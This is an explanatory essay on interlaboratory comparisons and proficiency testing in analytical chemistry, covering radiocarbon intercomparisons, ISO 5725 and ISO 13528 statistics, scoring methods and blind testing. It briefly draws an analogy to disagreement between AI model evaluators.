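# Interlaboratory Comparison and Proficiency Testing as Models for Agreement Between AI Evaluators

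## What does comparing laboratories show that one laboratory cannot see?

In an interlaboratory comparison, two or more laboratories measure the same item, or very similar items, under conditions that an organiser fixes in advance. If the organiser also grades each laboratory against criteria set beforehand, the comparison is a proficiency test. Both definitions come from ISO/IEC 17043, *Conformity assessment* (2023), an international standard for organisations that run proficiency tests. Chemists, hospital laboratories and national measurement institutes have run such comparisons for decades, because laboratories that trust their own results keep finding that those results do not match.

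Radiocarbon laboratories, for example, estimate the age of once-living material from the carbon-14 left in it and report that age with an error, such as 5,000 ± 60 years. In 1981, twenty laboratories from around the world each received the same eight wood samples, all from a 200-year run of tree rings, and dated them as they would any routine sample. *An Overview of Some Interlaboratory Studies* (Scott, Baxter and colleagues, 1990) reports that the gap between the oldest and youngest dates for the same sample ranged from 310 to 730 years.

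With twenty results, chance alone puts the highest and lowest nearly four standard deviations apart, so the range by itself proves little. A better test is to calculate how much each laboratory would have to increase its quoted error to account for the scatter. Fourteen of the twenty needed an increase, and for seven of those it was too large to attribute to chance. Many laboratories also gave dates that were consistently too old or too young, by as much as 200 years.

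### Why repeating the measurement does not help

Every measurement has a target, some quantity that the laboratory wants to know. Metrologists, the scientists who study measurement itself, call it the measurand. For the wood it was an age. A simpler one is the concentration of lead in a bottle of water, in micrograms per litre. A laboratory's result is then a sum:

result = true value + bias + random error

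Random error raises some results and lowers others, while bias stays the same each time the laboratory repeats the measurement.

Suppose the true concentration is 50.0, and laboratory A calibrates its instrument with a solution that has weakened on the shelf, so its readings are 6 per cent too high on average. A analyses the water ten times. The readings average 53.0, with a standard deviation of 1.0. Random errors partly cancel in an average, so the standard deviation of the average is smaller, at 1.0 divided by the square root of 10, or about 0.3. If A gives this as its stated error, 0.3 is its standard uncertainty (u). Laboratories often report a larger figure, the expanded uncertainty (U), which is u multiplied by the coverage factor, a term listed in IAS's *Calibration lab definitions* (2022), a glossary from an accreditation body. The factor is usually 2, so that the interval should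 contain the true value about 95 per cent of the time. Using this factor, A reports 53.0 ± 0.6.

Now A has doubts and analyses the water a hundred times. Its u falls to 0.1 and the report becomes 53.0 ± 0.2. The interval is a third as wide, but the error in the result has not changed. A cannot detect the problem from its own notebook, because the readings agree with each other and all depend on the same bad solution.

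Laboratory B has a sound solution, analyses water from the same batch ten times and reports 50.1 ± 0.6. The two results differ by 2.9. The standard uncertainty of that difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard uncertainties, which is about 0.45 here. The difference is more than six times as large, so at least one laboratory has an error that its stated uncertainty does not cover.

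This works because subtracting B's result from A's cancels the true value, leaving the difference between their biases plus a little random error. Two laboratories can therefore discover a bias without anyone knowing the right answer. But the subtraction also removes any bias they share. If A and B had bought the same faulty solution, they would have agreed on 53 and both been wrong. Finding out which laboratory is off also takes more than two participants, or a value from outside.

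*The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories* (Thompson, Ellison and Wood, 2006) describes the two main internal checks a laboratory uses. Before relying on a method, the laboratory validates it by estimating its errors once, under plausible conditions of use. It then analyses a control material with every run of samples and plots the results on a chart to detect drift. Thompson and colleagues grant that the two checks together are enough in principle. In practice, unknown influences can interfere during validation, and many fields have no certified reference material (a material whose value other laboratories have already established) to check against. A bias that was there on the first day is then part of the control chart's baseline, so the chart does not reveal it. Thompson and colleagues conclude that a laboratory with no external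 reference could carry serious errors for a long time.

A careful laboratory also widens its uncertainty to allow for its calibration solution, balance, room temperature and so on, but it can only allow for effects it has thought of. G-Chron (2024), a proficiency testing scheme for laboratories that date rocks, recommends that participants with unsatisfactory results look for unsuspected sources of bias and for components missing from their uncertainty budget, the itemised list a laboratory uses to calculate its stated error.

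### Hidden duplicates

If this account is right, a laboratory's stated error should cover the differences between its own repeats but not the differences between laboratories. Radiocarbon laboratories tested this in the second half of the 1980s, in a four-year exercise with more than 50 participants and over 600 dates. The organisers included pairs of samples of the same material and did not tell the laboratories which samples were paired. *An Overview of All Three Stages of the International Radiocarbon Intercomparison* (Scott, Aitchison and colleagues, 1990) analysed the 38 laboratories that had finished the last of the three stages and at least one of the others.

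For each hidden pair, they divided the difference between the two dates by the uncertainty that the laboratory's quoted errors implied for that difference. Most of these ratios were below 1, so the quoted errors were about right within a single laboratory. However, ten of the 38 laboratories quoted errors that were too small even for their own repeats.

The problem was worse between laboratories. Twelve of the 38 had a statistically significant bias, in some cases of several hundred years. Even after a correction for bias, only eight had quoted errors that could plausibly explain how far their dates lay from the common value. This was partly because some laboratories' bias changed size, or even sign, from one stage of the exercise to the next. A laboratory's bias stays the same only while it keeps the same standards and routine. Some laboratories found the cause of their fluctuations and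 corrected it.

This study has a weakness that follows from the subtraction above. Scott and colleagues typically used the median of all the laboratories' results as a sample's true age, so a bias common to most of the laboratories would not have shown up. *Preliminary Results from Glasgow International Radiocarbon Intercomparison* (2023) describes a more recent exercise that included samples of known age as an independent check on accuracy. The exercise kept the duplicates and added samples that link it to earlier exercises.

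The results also depend on what the organisers send and to whom. In an earlier British exercise, six laboratories dated the same samples and agreed closely, and their quoted errors matched the scatter well. They had received ready-made benzene, the liquid in which many laboratories of the time counted radioactive decays, so the comparison left out the chemistry that turns wood or bone into benzene. The hidden-duplicate study only partly supports blaming that chemistry for the disagreement over the tree rings a little later. For laboratories that used accelerators, most of the variation came from sampling and pretreatment. But for laboratories that counted decays in a liquid, the counting stage alone, which the British exercise had tested, accounted for 57 per cent of the variation. Perhaps the six agreed more closely because laboratories in one country were more alike than twenty from around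 the world.

### Four reasons to compare

The purpose of a laboratory comparison determines who takes part and which methods they use. A comparison might, for example, use a large batch of flour that contains a little cadmium.

A collaborative study assesses a method. All the laboratories follow the same written protocol, so any remaining spread is attributed to the method. A proficiency test assesses the laboratories. Each one normally uses the method it uses for its customers, and the organiser scores its result by comparing it with an assigned value, an estimate of the true cadmium content. A certification study measures the flour itself. The organiser uses results from the best laboratories and the least biased methods to give the batch a value and an uncertainty, so that other laboratories can use it as a reference material. In a key comparison, the participants are national metrology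 institutes, which maintain their countries' measurement standards, and the item might be a metal weight rather than flour. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures has these comparisons carried out to support claims that one country's measurements are equivalent to another's.

*Interlaboratory studies*, from the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), separates studies of methods, laboratories and materials in the same way, and advises against vague names such as "round robin", which people use for any of them. IUPAC also considers it usually undesirable to pursue more than one of these objectives in the same study, since each needs its own statistical model and treatment of outliers. Suppose one laboratory reports twice as much cadmium as everyone else. In a proficiency test, that result is the finding, and the laboratory needs to be told. In a certification study,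 the organiser has to decide whether to leave it out, because it could distort the certified value for everyone who later buys the flour. In a collaborative study, it might mean that one step of the protocol is ambiguous.

ISO/IEC do not usually apply the term proficiency testing to collaborative studies, certification studies or key comparisons, because participants in those must have established their competence beforehand and the organiser takes it for granted.

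### One round, from the bottle to the report

In most rounds of a proficiency test, the organiser, formally called the proficiency testing provider, prepares a batch of material that resembles what the laboratories handle every day, divides it into portions, and checks that the portions are alike. If one bottle holds more cadmium than the next, the laboratories' results will differ partly because of the bottles, and nobody can separate that difference from the rest afterwards. ISO/IEC require this check in every round, after packaging, though they allow an earlier one where packaging should make no difference. The material must also stay stable until the round is over. If the provider cannot ensure that, it must measure the instability and either add it to the uncertainty of the assigned value or allow for it when grading the results.

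The provider then sends out the portions with instructions, chiefly to treat the sample like any routine sample. Each laboratory measures it without knowing the assigned value and reports a result by a fixed date, in many schemes with an uncertainty. Thompson and colleagues say that the provider must reject late results and that a laboratory cannot correct or withdraw a submitted result, even to fix a copying error, because the test covers calculating, checking and reporting as well as the chemistry. After the deadline, the provider analyses and scores the results and sends each laboratory a report showing how it compares with the others, which are identified only by code numbers. Laboratories that did badly can ask for advice. Thompson and colleagues expect between two and ten rounds a year.

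Participants have to trust the provider that runs the scheme, and much of ISO/IEC 17043 deals with that. The standard requires the provider to resist commercial and financial pressure and to keep participants' identities confidential unless they waive this. Before the scheme starts, the provider must also write a plan covering the statistics, the origin of the assigned value, and the measures it will take to prevent collusion or falsified results. It may pay another firm to make the samples, but it must design the scheme, evaluate the results and authorise the reports itself. To deter collusion, Thompson and colleagues suggest telling participants that a round may occasionally contain more than one material, so that two laboratories that compare results cannot be sure they tested the same one.

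Extra effort on test samples is harder to prevent. Laboratories show their scores to customers and accreditation assessors, so analysts have a reason to take more care with a test sample than with ordinary work. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that providers usually cannot detect or eliminate this extra effort. Occasionally a provider sends the sample through an ordinary customer so that the laboratory does not know it is a test.

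ISO/IEC use the word "laboratory" for any organisation that provides information on items from experimental observation, and a test item can be a data set. By that definition, the developers, independent organisations and government institutes that score AI models are laboratories too. Each gives a model a set of tasks and reports a score, sometimes with an error margin from repeated runs. The tasks are run through a harness, the software that prompts the model, gives it tools and collects its answers. If one evaluator's harness cuts off long answers, the model loses marks on every run, and more runs will only narrow the margin around a score that is too low. Two evaluators with different scores for the same model are in much the same position as laboratories A and B, except that A and B tested the same water, while the developer may have updated the model between the two evaluators' tests.

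## How much do competent laboratories differ when they follow the same method?

The radiocarbon laboratories prepared and counted their samples in different ways, so some of their disagreement may have come from the choice of method. In a collaborative study, every laboratory follows the same written protocol.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) explains how to run and analyse such a study in ISO 5725, a standard in several parts that national bodies reissue unchanged. Standards Malaysia's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2002) is Part 1, with the definitions and the statistical model. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Accuracy (Trueness and Precision) of Measurement Methods and Results* (2021) is Part 2, with the calculations. "Trueness" means freedom from bias. ISO invented the word because members of some professions, such as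 doctors and lawyers, objected to "bias".

### The model

ISO 5725 treats every result as a sum of three parts:

y = m + B + e

Here m is the general mean, the average that all laboratories using the method would get for this material. B is the laboratory's own bias, and e is the random error in a single measurement.

This looks like the sum in the previous section, but B is the laboratory's distance from the general mean, whereas bias was the distance from the true value. Suppose a method for measuring sulphur never extracts all of it. Every laboratory that uses the method gets low results, so the shortfall is part of m, and the organiser needs a reference material to find it. The shortfall does not affect comparisons between two laboratories that use the same method.

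The model gives two standard deviations. The repeatability standard deviation (s_r) is the spread of results when one operator measures identical samples with the same equipment within a short time. The reproducibility standard deviation (s_R) is the spread when different laboratories, with different operators and equipment, use the same method on identical samples. Since a result from a randomly chosen laboratory contains both B and e, their variances add:

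s_R² = s_L² + s_r²

where s_L² is the between-laboratory variance. The model assumes that repeat scatter is about the same in every laboratory, so that one value of s_r will do for all of them.

ISO 5725 defines two limits on how far apart two results should be. About 95 per cent of the time, two results from one laboratory should differ by no more than the repeatability limit (r), and two results from different laboratories by no more than the reproducibility limit (R). *Format for the presentation of the summary of the results*, the reporting form of CIPAC, an international council for pesticide analysis, calculates them as r = 2.8 × s_r and R = 2.8 × s_R, where s_r and s_R are the corresponding standard deviations. The 2.8 is 1.96, the usual multiplier for 95 per cent, times the square root of 2, because the difference between two results contains the random error of both.

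These figures are useful only if the participants resemble the laboratories that will use the method later. Standards Malaysia therefore warns against filling a study with the laboratories that developed the method, or with specialised reference laboratories, to show how well the method works when experts use it. The operators should be the people who normally do the work, and in general they should get no explanation beyond the written method.

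### Five laboratories, three results each

Five invented laboratories measure the sugar in a breakfast cereal, in grams per 100 grams. Each follows the same protocol and reports three results.

| Laboratory | Results | Average | Distance from general mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.1, 10.2, 10.3 | 10.2 | +0.2 |
| B | 9.8, 9.9, 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| C | 10.5, 10.6, 10.7 | 10.6 | +0.6 |
| D | 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 | 10.1 | +0.1 |
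| E | 9.1, 9.2, 9.3 | 9.2 | −0.8 |

The general mean is 10.0. Each laboratory's three results are 0.1 below its own average, equal to it and 0.1 above it. The squared deviations add up to 0.02, and dividing by 2 (one less than the number of results) gives a variance of 0.01. All five laboratories have this variance, so s_r is the square root of 0.01, or 0.10.

The squared distances of the laboratory averages from the general mean are 0.04, 0.01, 0.36, 0.01 and 0.64, which add up to 1.06. Dividing by 4 gives a variance of 0.265. A small part of this, 0.01 / 3 = 0.0033, is repeat scatter that remains after averaging three results. Subtracting it leaves a between-laboratory variance of 0.2617, so s_L is about 0.51. Adding the full repeatability variance of 0.01 gives 0.2717, so s_R is about 0.52.

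The spread between laboratories is about five times the spread within one. The repeatability limit, for two results from the same laboratory, is r = 0.28, and the reproducibility limit, for results from two different laboratories, is R = 1.46. Laboratory D would look for a mistake if it got 9.5 and 10.8 from the same box of cereal, but that difference is within the limit for two different laboratories.

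Laboratory E, working alone, would calculate a standard uncertainty of 0.10 divided by the square root of 3 and report 9.2 ± 0.12. The general mean is far outside that interval. Even an unlimited number of repeats would reduce the spread between laboratories only from 0.52 to 0.51.

Five laboratories are too few to estimate the spread precisely. If laboratory averages follow a normal distribution, the 95 per cent interval for their standard deviation, estimated here at 0.51, runs from about 0.3 to 1.5. Standards Malaysia also cautions that the 95 per cent probability attached to r and R may be considerably off when fewer than 30 laboratories take part.

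The fivefold gap is also larger than usual. *The 'Horwitz ratio'* (2015) examined food-analysis trials reported between 1990 and 2000 and found a median ratio of s_R to s_r close to 2, though some ratios were much higher. Even at a ratio of 2, three quarters of the variance lies between laboratories, so endless repetition would bring a laboratory's average only about 13 per cent closer, in standard deviation, to what other laboratories would find.

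### The Youden plot

When a laboratory measures the same cereal three times, the operator usually knows that the portions are identical, so a second reading of 10.6 after a first of 10.1 looks like a mistake. If the operator quietly redoes it, s_r comes out too small. The statistician W. J. Youden popularised a design that avoids this, in which the organiser sends each laboratory two similar but not identical samples to measure once each.

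Suppose the second cereal contains slightly more sugar than the first. The five laboratories report:

| Laboratory | First cereal | Second cereal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.1 | 10.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 9.8 | 10.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 10.5 | 11.1 | 0.6 |
| D | 10.0 | 10.6 | 0.6 |
| E | 9.1 | 9.7 | 0.6 |

On a Youden plot, each laboratory is one point, with its result for the first cereal on the horizontal axis and its result for the second on the vertical axis. Lines through the two medians, here 10.0 and 10.6, divide the plot into quarters.

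If laboratories had only random error, a high result on the first cereal would not help predict the result on the second, and the points would spread evenly over all four quarters. But a laboratory with a weak calibration solution reads high on both cereals, which moves its point up and right, and one that loses sugar during extraction reads low on both, which moves its point down and left. Bias therefore stretches the points along a diagonal. In the example, A and C are in the upper right quarter, B and E are in the lower left, D is at the centre, and the other two quarters are empty.

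The scatter of points across the diagonal reflects random error, because subtracting a laboratory's first result from its second cancels its bias. The differences in the last column have a standard deviation of 0.14. Each difference contains two random errors, so dividing by the square root of 2 gives 0.10, the same s_r as before, without any repeated measurements.

This works only if the samples are similar. If E loses a tenth of the sugar, its bias is about −1 percentage point in a cereal with 10 per cent sugar and −4 percentage points in one with 40 per cent. The subtraction would then leave part of the bias, which would look like random error.

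### Whether to drop laboratory E

Laboratory E's results agree with each other but are well below everyone else's. Before calculating the final figures, the organiser has to decide whether to keep them. ISO 5725 includes two tests that help with this decision. Cochran's test checks whether one laboratory's repeats scatter too much, by dividing the largest within-laboratory variance by the sum of all of them. The result here is 0.01 divided by 0.05, or 0.2, far below the 5 per cent critical value of 0.684, so the test finds no excessive scatter.

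Grubbs' test checks whether one laboratory's average is too far from the rest. The statistic is the distance between the most extreme average and the general mean, divided by the standard deviation of the averages. For E this is 0.8 divided by 0.515, or 1.55. For five laboratories, the Bureau of Indian Standards text lists critical values of 1.715 at the 5 per cent level and 1.764 at the 1 per cent level. A laboratory whose statistic exceeds only the lower value is a "straggler", and one whose statistic exceeds both is an outlier. E's statistic is below both values, so its results stay in the analysis.

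That result is weak evidence, because the test rarely rejects a laboratory in such a small group. An extreme laboratory inflates the standard deviation that the test divides by, so with five laboratories the statistic cannot exceed 1.79, however wrong one of them is. If the other four averages stayed the same, E's would have to fall to about 8.3 to count as a straggler and about 6.8 to count as an outlier.

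When a test flags a laboratory, the organiser first looks for a technical explanation, such as a copying error or the wrong sample. Copying errors can be corrected, but if the organiser finds an error and cannot recover the correct result, they discard the result. They keep unexplained stragglers but discard unexplained outliers, unless the statistician has a good reason to keep an outlier.

Most people would drop a result from the wrong sample, since it has nothing to do with the method, but they disagree about unexplained outliers. Keeping one lets a single laboratory dominate the estimate, perhaps because of a blunder that nobody could trace. Dropping it makes the method look better than it may be. Without laboratory E, the reproducibility standard deviation s_R falls from 0.52 to 0.31 and the reproducibility limit R from 1.46 to 0.86. If E was an ordinary laboratory that misread an ambiguous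 step, future users of the method will misread it too and disagree by more than the published R allows.

The standard acknowledges part of this objection. Any procedure that rejects outliers makes the spread look somewhat smaller than it is, unless the statistician corrects for it. Removing the most extreme laboratory can also make the next one look extreme, which may lead to further rejections. IUPAC therefore recommends rejecting no more than two ninths of the results for any one material, which means one laboratory in a study of five. Robust statistics, covered in Part 5 of ISO 5725, instead reduce the influence of extreme values without rejecting any. ISO 5725 also requires the panel in charge of the study to ask whether the outliers point to a defect in the written method, which seems the more useful question for E.

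E's score in a proficiency test and the best way to combine five results that disagree this much are separate questions.

### The Horwitz curve

An interlaboratory trial gives the spread for one method. William Horwitz of the US Food and Drug Administration studied the results of thousands of these trials, mostly from food analysis, in which laboratories analysed duplicate samples blind. He found that the relative spread between laboratories, s_R as a percentage of the amount present, depended mainly on concentration. The substance, the food and the type of instrument seemed to make little difference.

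The Royal Society of Chemistry's *The amazing Horwitz function* (2004) gives the formula:

σ = 0.02 × c^0.8495

where σ is the expected reproducibility standard deviation and c is the concentration as a mass fraction, so that c is 1 for a pure substance and 0.01 for 1 per cent. Dividing both sides by c shows that the relative spread doubles each time the concentration falls by a factor of 100. It is 2 per cent for a pure substance, 4 per cent at a concentration of 1 per cent, 8 per cent at 100 parts per million and 16 per cent at 1 part per million.

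For a food with 1 gram of salt per 100 grams, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.04 grams. For flour with 0.1 milligrams of cadmium per kilogram, it gives 0.023 milligrams, or 23 per cent of the amount present. R is about 0.063 milligrams per kilogram, so one competent laboratory could report 0.07 milligrams per kilogram and another 0.13 for the same flour, and neither would have reason to suspect a mistake.

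Chemists use the formula as a benchmark by dividing the s_R from a trial by the Horwitz value for that concentration. They regard the method as flawed if this ratio, called the Horrat, is well above 1. The cereal is 10 per cent sugar, so its Horwitz value is 0.28 grams per 100 grams. The Horrat is 1.8 with laboratory E and 1.1 without it, so whether the method looks poor or ordinary could depend on whether that laboratory is included.

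*The Horwitz Function Revisited* tested the curve on 7,502 observations from trials between 1915 and 1995, and the observations followed it well at concentrations down to about 10 parts per billion. Individual trials scatter around the curve, partly because a typical trial has only 10 to 20 laboratories. The Royal Society of Chemistry estimates that having so few laboratories can easily shift a measured s_R by 30 per cent either way.

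Below that concentration the formula overestimates the spread. It predicts 32 per cent at 10 parts per billion and 45 per cent at 1 part per billion, but the spread in real trials levels off at about 20 to 25 per cent. The Royal Society of Chemistry's explanation is that a method with a larger spread would hardly give useful numbers, because many results would fall below the detection limit. If so, the spread levels off partly because the worst methods never reach a trial.

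Another criticism is that the curve describes old methods. Thompson (2000), in *Recent trends in inter-laboratory precision at ppb and sub-ppb concentrations*, supports this for trace concentrations. Recent trials below 100 parts per billion had consistently smaller spreads than the formula gives, and a constant relative spread fitted them better. At higher concentrations, the evidence is against the criticism, because trials from the 1920s and the 1990s lie on the same curve despite the new instruments introduced in between. These data end in the 1990s, so they cannot show whether the curve describes methods developed since.

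Nobody has derived the exponent from basic principles. The Royal Society of Chemistry asks whether the cause is physical or psychological, perhaps related to what analysts regard as fit for purpose. If laboratories stop refining a method once it is good enough, better instruments would make the work faster or cheaper without reducing the spread between laboratories. This would explain why the spread has not narrowed, but it is a conjecture.

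Horwitz's formula applies to laboratories that all follow one protocol. Early data from FAPAS, a proficiency testing scheme for food laboratories, fitted a similar curve, σ = 0.023 × c^0.826, but included variation between methods. The two curves are close at high concentrations and diverge at lower ones. At 1 part per million, the relative spread is 16 per cent on Horwitz's curve and about 25 per cent on the FAPAS curve.

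## How is a single laboratory's result scored in a proficiency test?

In the collaborative study of breakfast cereal, laboratory E found 9.2 grams of sugar per 100 grams. In a proficiency test, the provider would judge this result by subtracting an assigned value from it and dividing the difference by an allowance for error. Most disputes about a score concern how the provider chose the assigned value and the allowance.

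ISO 13528, the statistical companion to ISO/IEC 17043, describes the methods for scoring a laboratory's result. The current edition, ISO (2022), is a minor revision of ISO (2015) and uses the same scores.

### Choosing the assigned value

The provider can make the sample itself by weighing a known amount of sugar into a base that contains none. It then calculates the concentration from the masses, a method ISO calls formulation. The calculation is precise, but the sample may not behave like real food. An added substance is often easier to extract than the same substance occurring naturally, so a laboratory with a poor extraction step could look better than it is. Glass containers also absorb mercury compounds, so a water sample can contain less mercury than the provider put in.

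A provider that sends out a certified reference material can score each result against the certified value. But buying a unit for every participant is expensive, and laboratories may recognise the material.

A single reference laboratory can also measure the sample, either with a method whose errors it understands thoroughly or by comparing the sample side by side with a certified reference material. If the certified value is 9.60 and the laboratory's results for the cereal average 0.40 higher than its results for the reference material, the assigned value is 10.00. Any bias that is the same for both materials cancels in the subtraction.

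Another option is to give randomly chosen portions to several expert laboratories and combine their results. Each laboratory states an uncertainty, and the provider should check that these uncertainties explain the spread of the results before relying on them.

The cheapest option is a consensus of the participants' own results, which needs no extra measurements. Some of those results are usually badly wrong, so the provider needs an average that a few bad results cannot change much.

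### A robust mean, step by step

ISO's standard recipe, Algorithm A, pulls extreme results inwards. Applied to the five laboratory averages from the cereal study (9.2, 9.9, 10.1, 10.2 and 10.6), it works like this:

1. Take the median, 10.1, as a first estimate of the mean.
2. Find each result's distance from the median: 0.9, 0.2, 0, 0.1 and 0.5. The median distance is 0.2. Multiply it by 1.483, which converts a median distance into a standard deviation for normally distributed data, to get 0.297.
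3. Multiply 0.297 by 1.5 and set limits that far on either side of 10.1, at 9.655 and 10.545. Move any result outside the limits to the nearest one. E's 9.2 becomes 9.655 and C's 10.6 becomes 10.545.
4. Average the adjusted results, which gives 10.08. Multiply their standard deviation by 1.134, to make up for the pulling in, which gives 0.378.
5. Return to the original results and repeat steps 3 and 4 with the new mean and standard deviation, until neither changes in its third significant figure.

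In this example the limits widen on every pass. The lower limit drops to 9.51, then 9.38, 9.28 and 9.19, at which point E's result is inside the limits and the algorithm stops adjusting it. The procedure ends at the ordinary mean, 10.0, with a robust standard deviation of 0.58. The other four results are too few to limit E's influence. If E had been one of twenty laboratories, and the other nineteen had scattered around 10.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the algorithm would have adjusted E's result to about 9.5.

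Algorithm A protects against gross errors, even with five results. If E had misplaced a decimal point and reported 92, the ordinary mean would have been 26.6 and the robust mean about 10.5. ISO prefers that the provider remove such obvious errors before doing any calculations.

ISO estimates the standard uncertainty of a robust consensus as 1.25 times the robust standard deviation, divided by the square root of the number of participants. In this example the uncertainty is 0.33, which is far too large to judge a laboratory whose result is only 0.8 from the consensus. The rest of the example therefore uses an assigned value of 10.0 from a reference laboratory, with a standard uncertainty of 0.1.

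### How much error to allow

The most common score uses the standard deviation for proficiency assessment, σ_pt, as its allowance. According to ISO, an advantage of basing σ_pt on what users of the results need is that a score means the same thing in every round. Suppose a regulator tolerates errors of up to 0.9 grams. Because a result fails at three standard deviations, the provider divides 0.9 by 3 and sets σ_pt to 0.3 grams.

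The provider can also derive σ_pt from earlier rounds, a general model such as the Horwitz curve, a collaborative study of the method, or the results of the current round. For this cereal the values differ considerably: the Horwitz formula gives 0.28, the collaborative study gives 0.51 for an average of three results, and the robust standard deviation of the five averages is 0.58. E's result is 2.67 standard deviations low if σ_pt is 0.3, but only 1.4 low if it is 0.58, partly because E's own result widened the spread.

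ISO lists other problems with calculating the standard deviation from the current round. With 20 participants, it can vary by about 30 per cent either way from one round to the next. Roughly the same proportion of laboratories also passes each time, so a uniformly poor group looks acceptable and a very good group still has some members with bad scores.

In one of ISO's examples, a scheme for non-potable water accepts any result within three standard deviations of the participants' robust mean. The provider adds 4.0 micrograms per litre of a regulated substance to the water. The participants' robust mean is 3.2 and the standard deviation is 1.1, so a laboratory that found none of the substance would pass by this rule. The scheme therefore also fails any result below a tenth of the amount added.

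### Four scores for the same result

Laboratory E reports 9.2 and now claims a standard uncertainty of 0.25, which is meant to cover calibration and extraction as well as repeat scatter. In the formulas, x is E's result and X is the assigned value. Their standard uncertainties are u_x and u_X, and their expanded uncertainties, U_x and U_X, are twice as large.

z = (x − X) / σ_pt = −0.8 / 0.3 = −2.67

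z′ = (x − X) / √(σ_pt² + u_X²) = −0.8 / 0.316 = −2.53

zeta = (x − X) / √(u_x² + u_X²) = −0.8 / 0.269 = −2.97

En = (x − X) / √(U_x² + U_X²) = −0.8 / 0.539 = −1.49

The table shows the limits, which apply to the absolute value of the score, and what happens if E doubles its claimed uncertainty to 0.5 without changing its result.

| Score | Acceptable | Warning | Action | E claims u = 0.25 | E claims u = 0.5 |
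|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 2 or less | between 2 and 3 | 3 or more | −2.67 | −2.67 |
| z′ | 2 or less | between 2 and 3 | 3 or more | −2.53 | −2.53 |
| zeta | 2 or less | between 2 and 3 | 3 or more | −2.97 | −1.57 |
| En | below 1 | none | 1 or more | −1.49 | −0.78 |

The z score measures whether a result is close enough to the assigned value for the purpose σ_pt was chosen to serve. The formula does not include E's stated uncertainty, so E cannot improve its z score by stating a larger uncertainty. The limits of ±2 and ±3 come from the normal distribution. If competent laboratories' results vary around the assigned value with standard deviation σ_pt, about 5 per cent of their z scores fall outside ±2 and about 0.3 per cent outside ±3.

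The z′ score accounts for uncertainty in the assigned value, u_X. ISO treats this uncertainty as negligible when it is less than 0.3 times σ_pt, which is 0.09 here. Since u_X is 0.1, slightly above that limit, a careful provider might report z′. E gets a warning with either score.

Zeta measures whether the result is as close to the assigned value as the laboratory claims. If E had based its uncertainty only on its three repeats, u_x would have been about 0.06 and zeta −6.9. With u_x at 0.25 the claim is still doubtful, and at 0.5 it is consistent with the error. En measures the same thing using expanded uncertainties. When both expanded uncertainties are twice the standard ones, En is exactly half of zeta, so its limit of 1 corresponds to a zeta of 2. En has no warning zone, so E's claim of 0.25 gets only a warning on zeta but fails on En. Calibration laboratories conventionally use En,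 and national metrology institutes report a related quantity, the degree of equivalence.

A laboratory could therefore pass zeta and En by claiming a very large uncertainty, so ISO advises reading zeta together with z. A laboratory that repeatedly gets bad scores on both has left something important out of its uncertainty budget. One with a bad z but a good zeta probably knows how inaccurate its results are, though they are not accurate enough for the scheme. That may be acceptable if the laboratory only does rough screening. ISO also suggests flagging any claimed standard uncertainty above 1.5 times the participants' robust standard deviation. This catches careless claims, but ISO treats the flag only as a reason to check, because an unusual uncertainty can be valid.

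A single warning is weak evidence. If E's bias stays at −0.8, its z score will be close to −2.67 in every round. A competent laboratory would score below −2 in two consecutive rounds by chance about once in 2,000 pairs of rounds, so two such warnings are stronger evidence than one score just beyond −3. Some providers report combined scores, but ISO warns that an average over different substances can hide a bias in one of them.

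### When the participants are wrong together

A consensus value, like the medians in the radiocarbon exercise, includes any bias that most participants share. Its standard uncertainty does not account for that bias, and a laboratory that gets the right answer receives a bad score.

Medical schemes often score each laboratory only against the consensus of a peer group that uses the same instrument and method. A 2007 report prepared for the CDC, the US public health agency, noted that several methods for measuring LDL cholesterol and haemoglobin A1c, a marker of long-term blood sugar, were biased relative to a reference method. A laboratory using one of these methods could agree perfectly with its peers, but a doctor comparing its result with a treatment threshold would be using an inaccurate number.

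Peer groups are useful because some methods respond differently to a processed test sample even when they agree on fresh blood. A single assigned value would then penalise laboratories for the sample's defects. ISO allows separate assigned values when methods are not comparable. It also asks providers to compare a consensus with an independent reference value wherever a reliable one exists, and to look for the cause if the two differ by more than twice the standard uncertainty of the difference. This comparison seems the better protection, but it needs a reference value, and providers often use a consensus because they lack one.

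A pass can also mean little when the limits are wide. CLN, an American magazine for clinical laboratories, listed US criteria that accepted results within 30 per cent of the peer-group mean for the enzyme alkaline phosphatase and within 25 per cent for the hormone cortisol. In the magazine's view, such grading finds the real outliers but does not document excellent performance.

### Special care, shared answers and blind samples

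Every score rests on the assumption that the laboratory handled the test sample like any other. After the United States made proficiency testing compulsory for certain laboratories in the 1960s, anecdotal reports described some laboratories giving the samples special treatment. According to the CDC report, some analysed the samples several times and reported only the mean, or gave them all to their best analyst. Some compared answers with other laboratories before submitting. Regulations under a 1988 law banned these practices.

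Averaging repeat measurements would not help E much, because most of its error is bias, but collusion would improve its score. If E called laboratory D, which found 10.1, and reported the average of their two results, 9.65, its z score would shrink from −2.67 to −1.17. The provider would then rate E satisfactory, but E's customers would still get results 0.8 too low.

A blind test sends the sample through an ordinary customer so that the laboratory does not know to give it special treatment. In *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001) sent samples from up to 72 batches of blood to as many as 42 certified laboratories, once openly as test samples and once disguised as specimens from patients. A result was unacceptable if it was off by more than 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10 per cent, whichever was greater. The laboratories' results were unacceptable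 for 4.5 per cent of the open samples and 17.7 per cent of the blind ones.

In the first phase, 13 of 22 laboratories did significantly worse on blind samples than on open ones. Parsons and colleagues concluded that about 60 per cent of laboratories make special efforts on open samples, but that in most cases the difference is clinically insignificant. The claim of clinical insignificance is hard to reconcile with their finding that seven of the 22 laboratories passed the open test but scored below the 80 per cent pass mark on blind samples. Extra care on open samples may not explain the whole gap, since a disguised specimen also passes through the laboratory's ordinary reception and paperwork, where other mistakes can happen.

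Blind testing is more work for the organiser. In *Comparison of laboratory performance with blind and mail-distributed proficiency testing samples* (LaMotte, Guerrant and colleagues, 1977), hospital administrators and methadone centre officials sent simulated urine samples to their laboratories as though they came from patients. Each false patient needs a plausible name, form and container, and the test is no longer blind if laboratory staff notice the deception.

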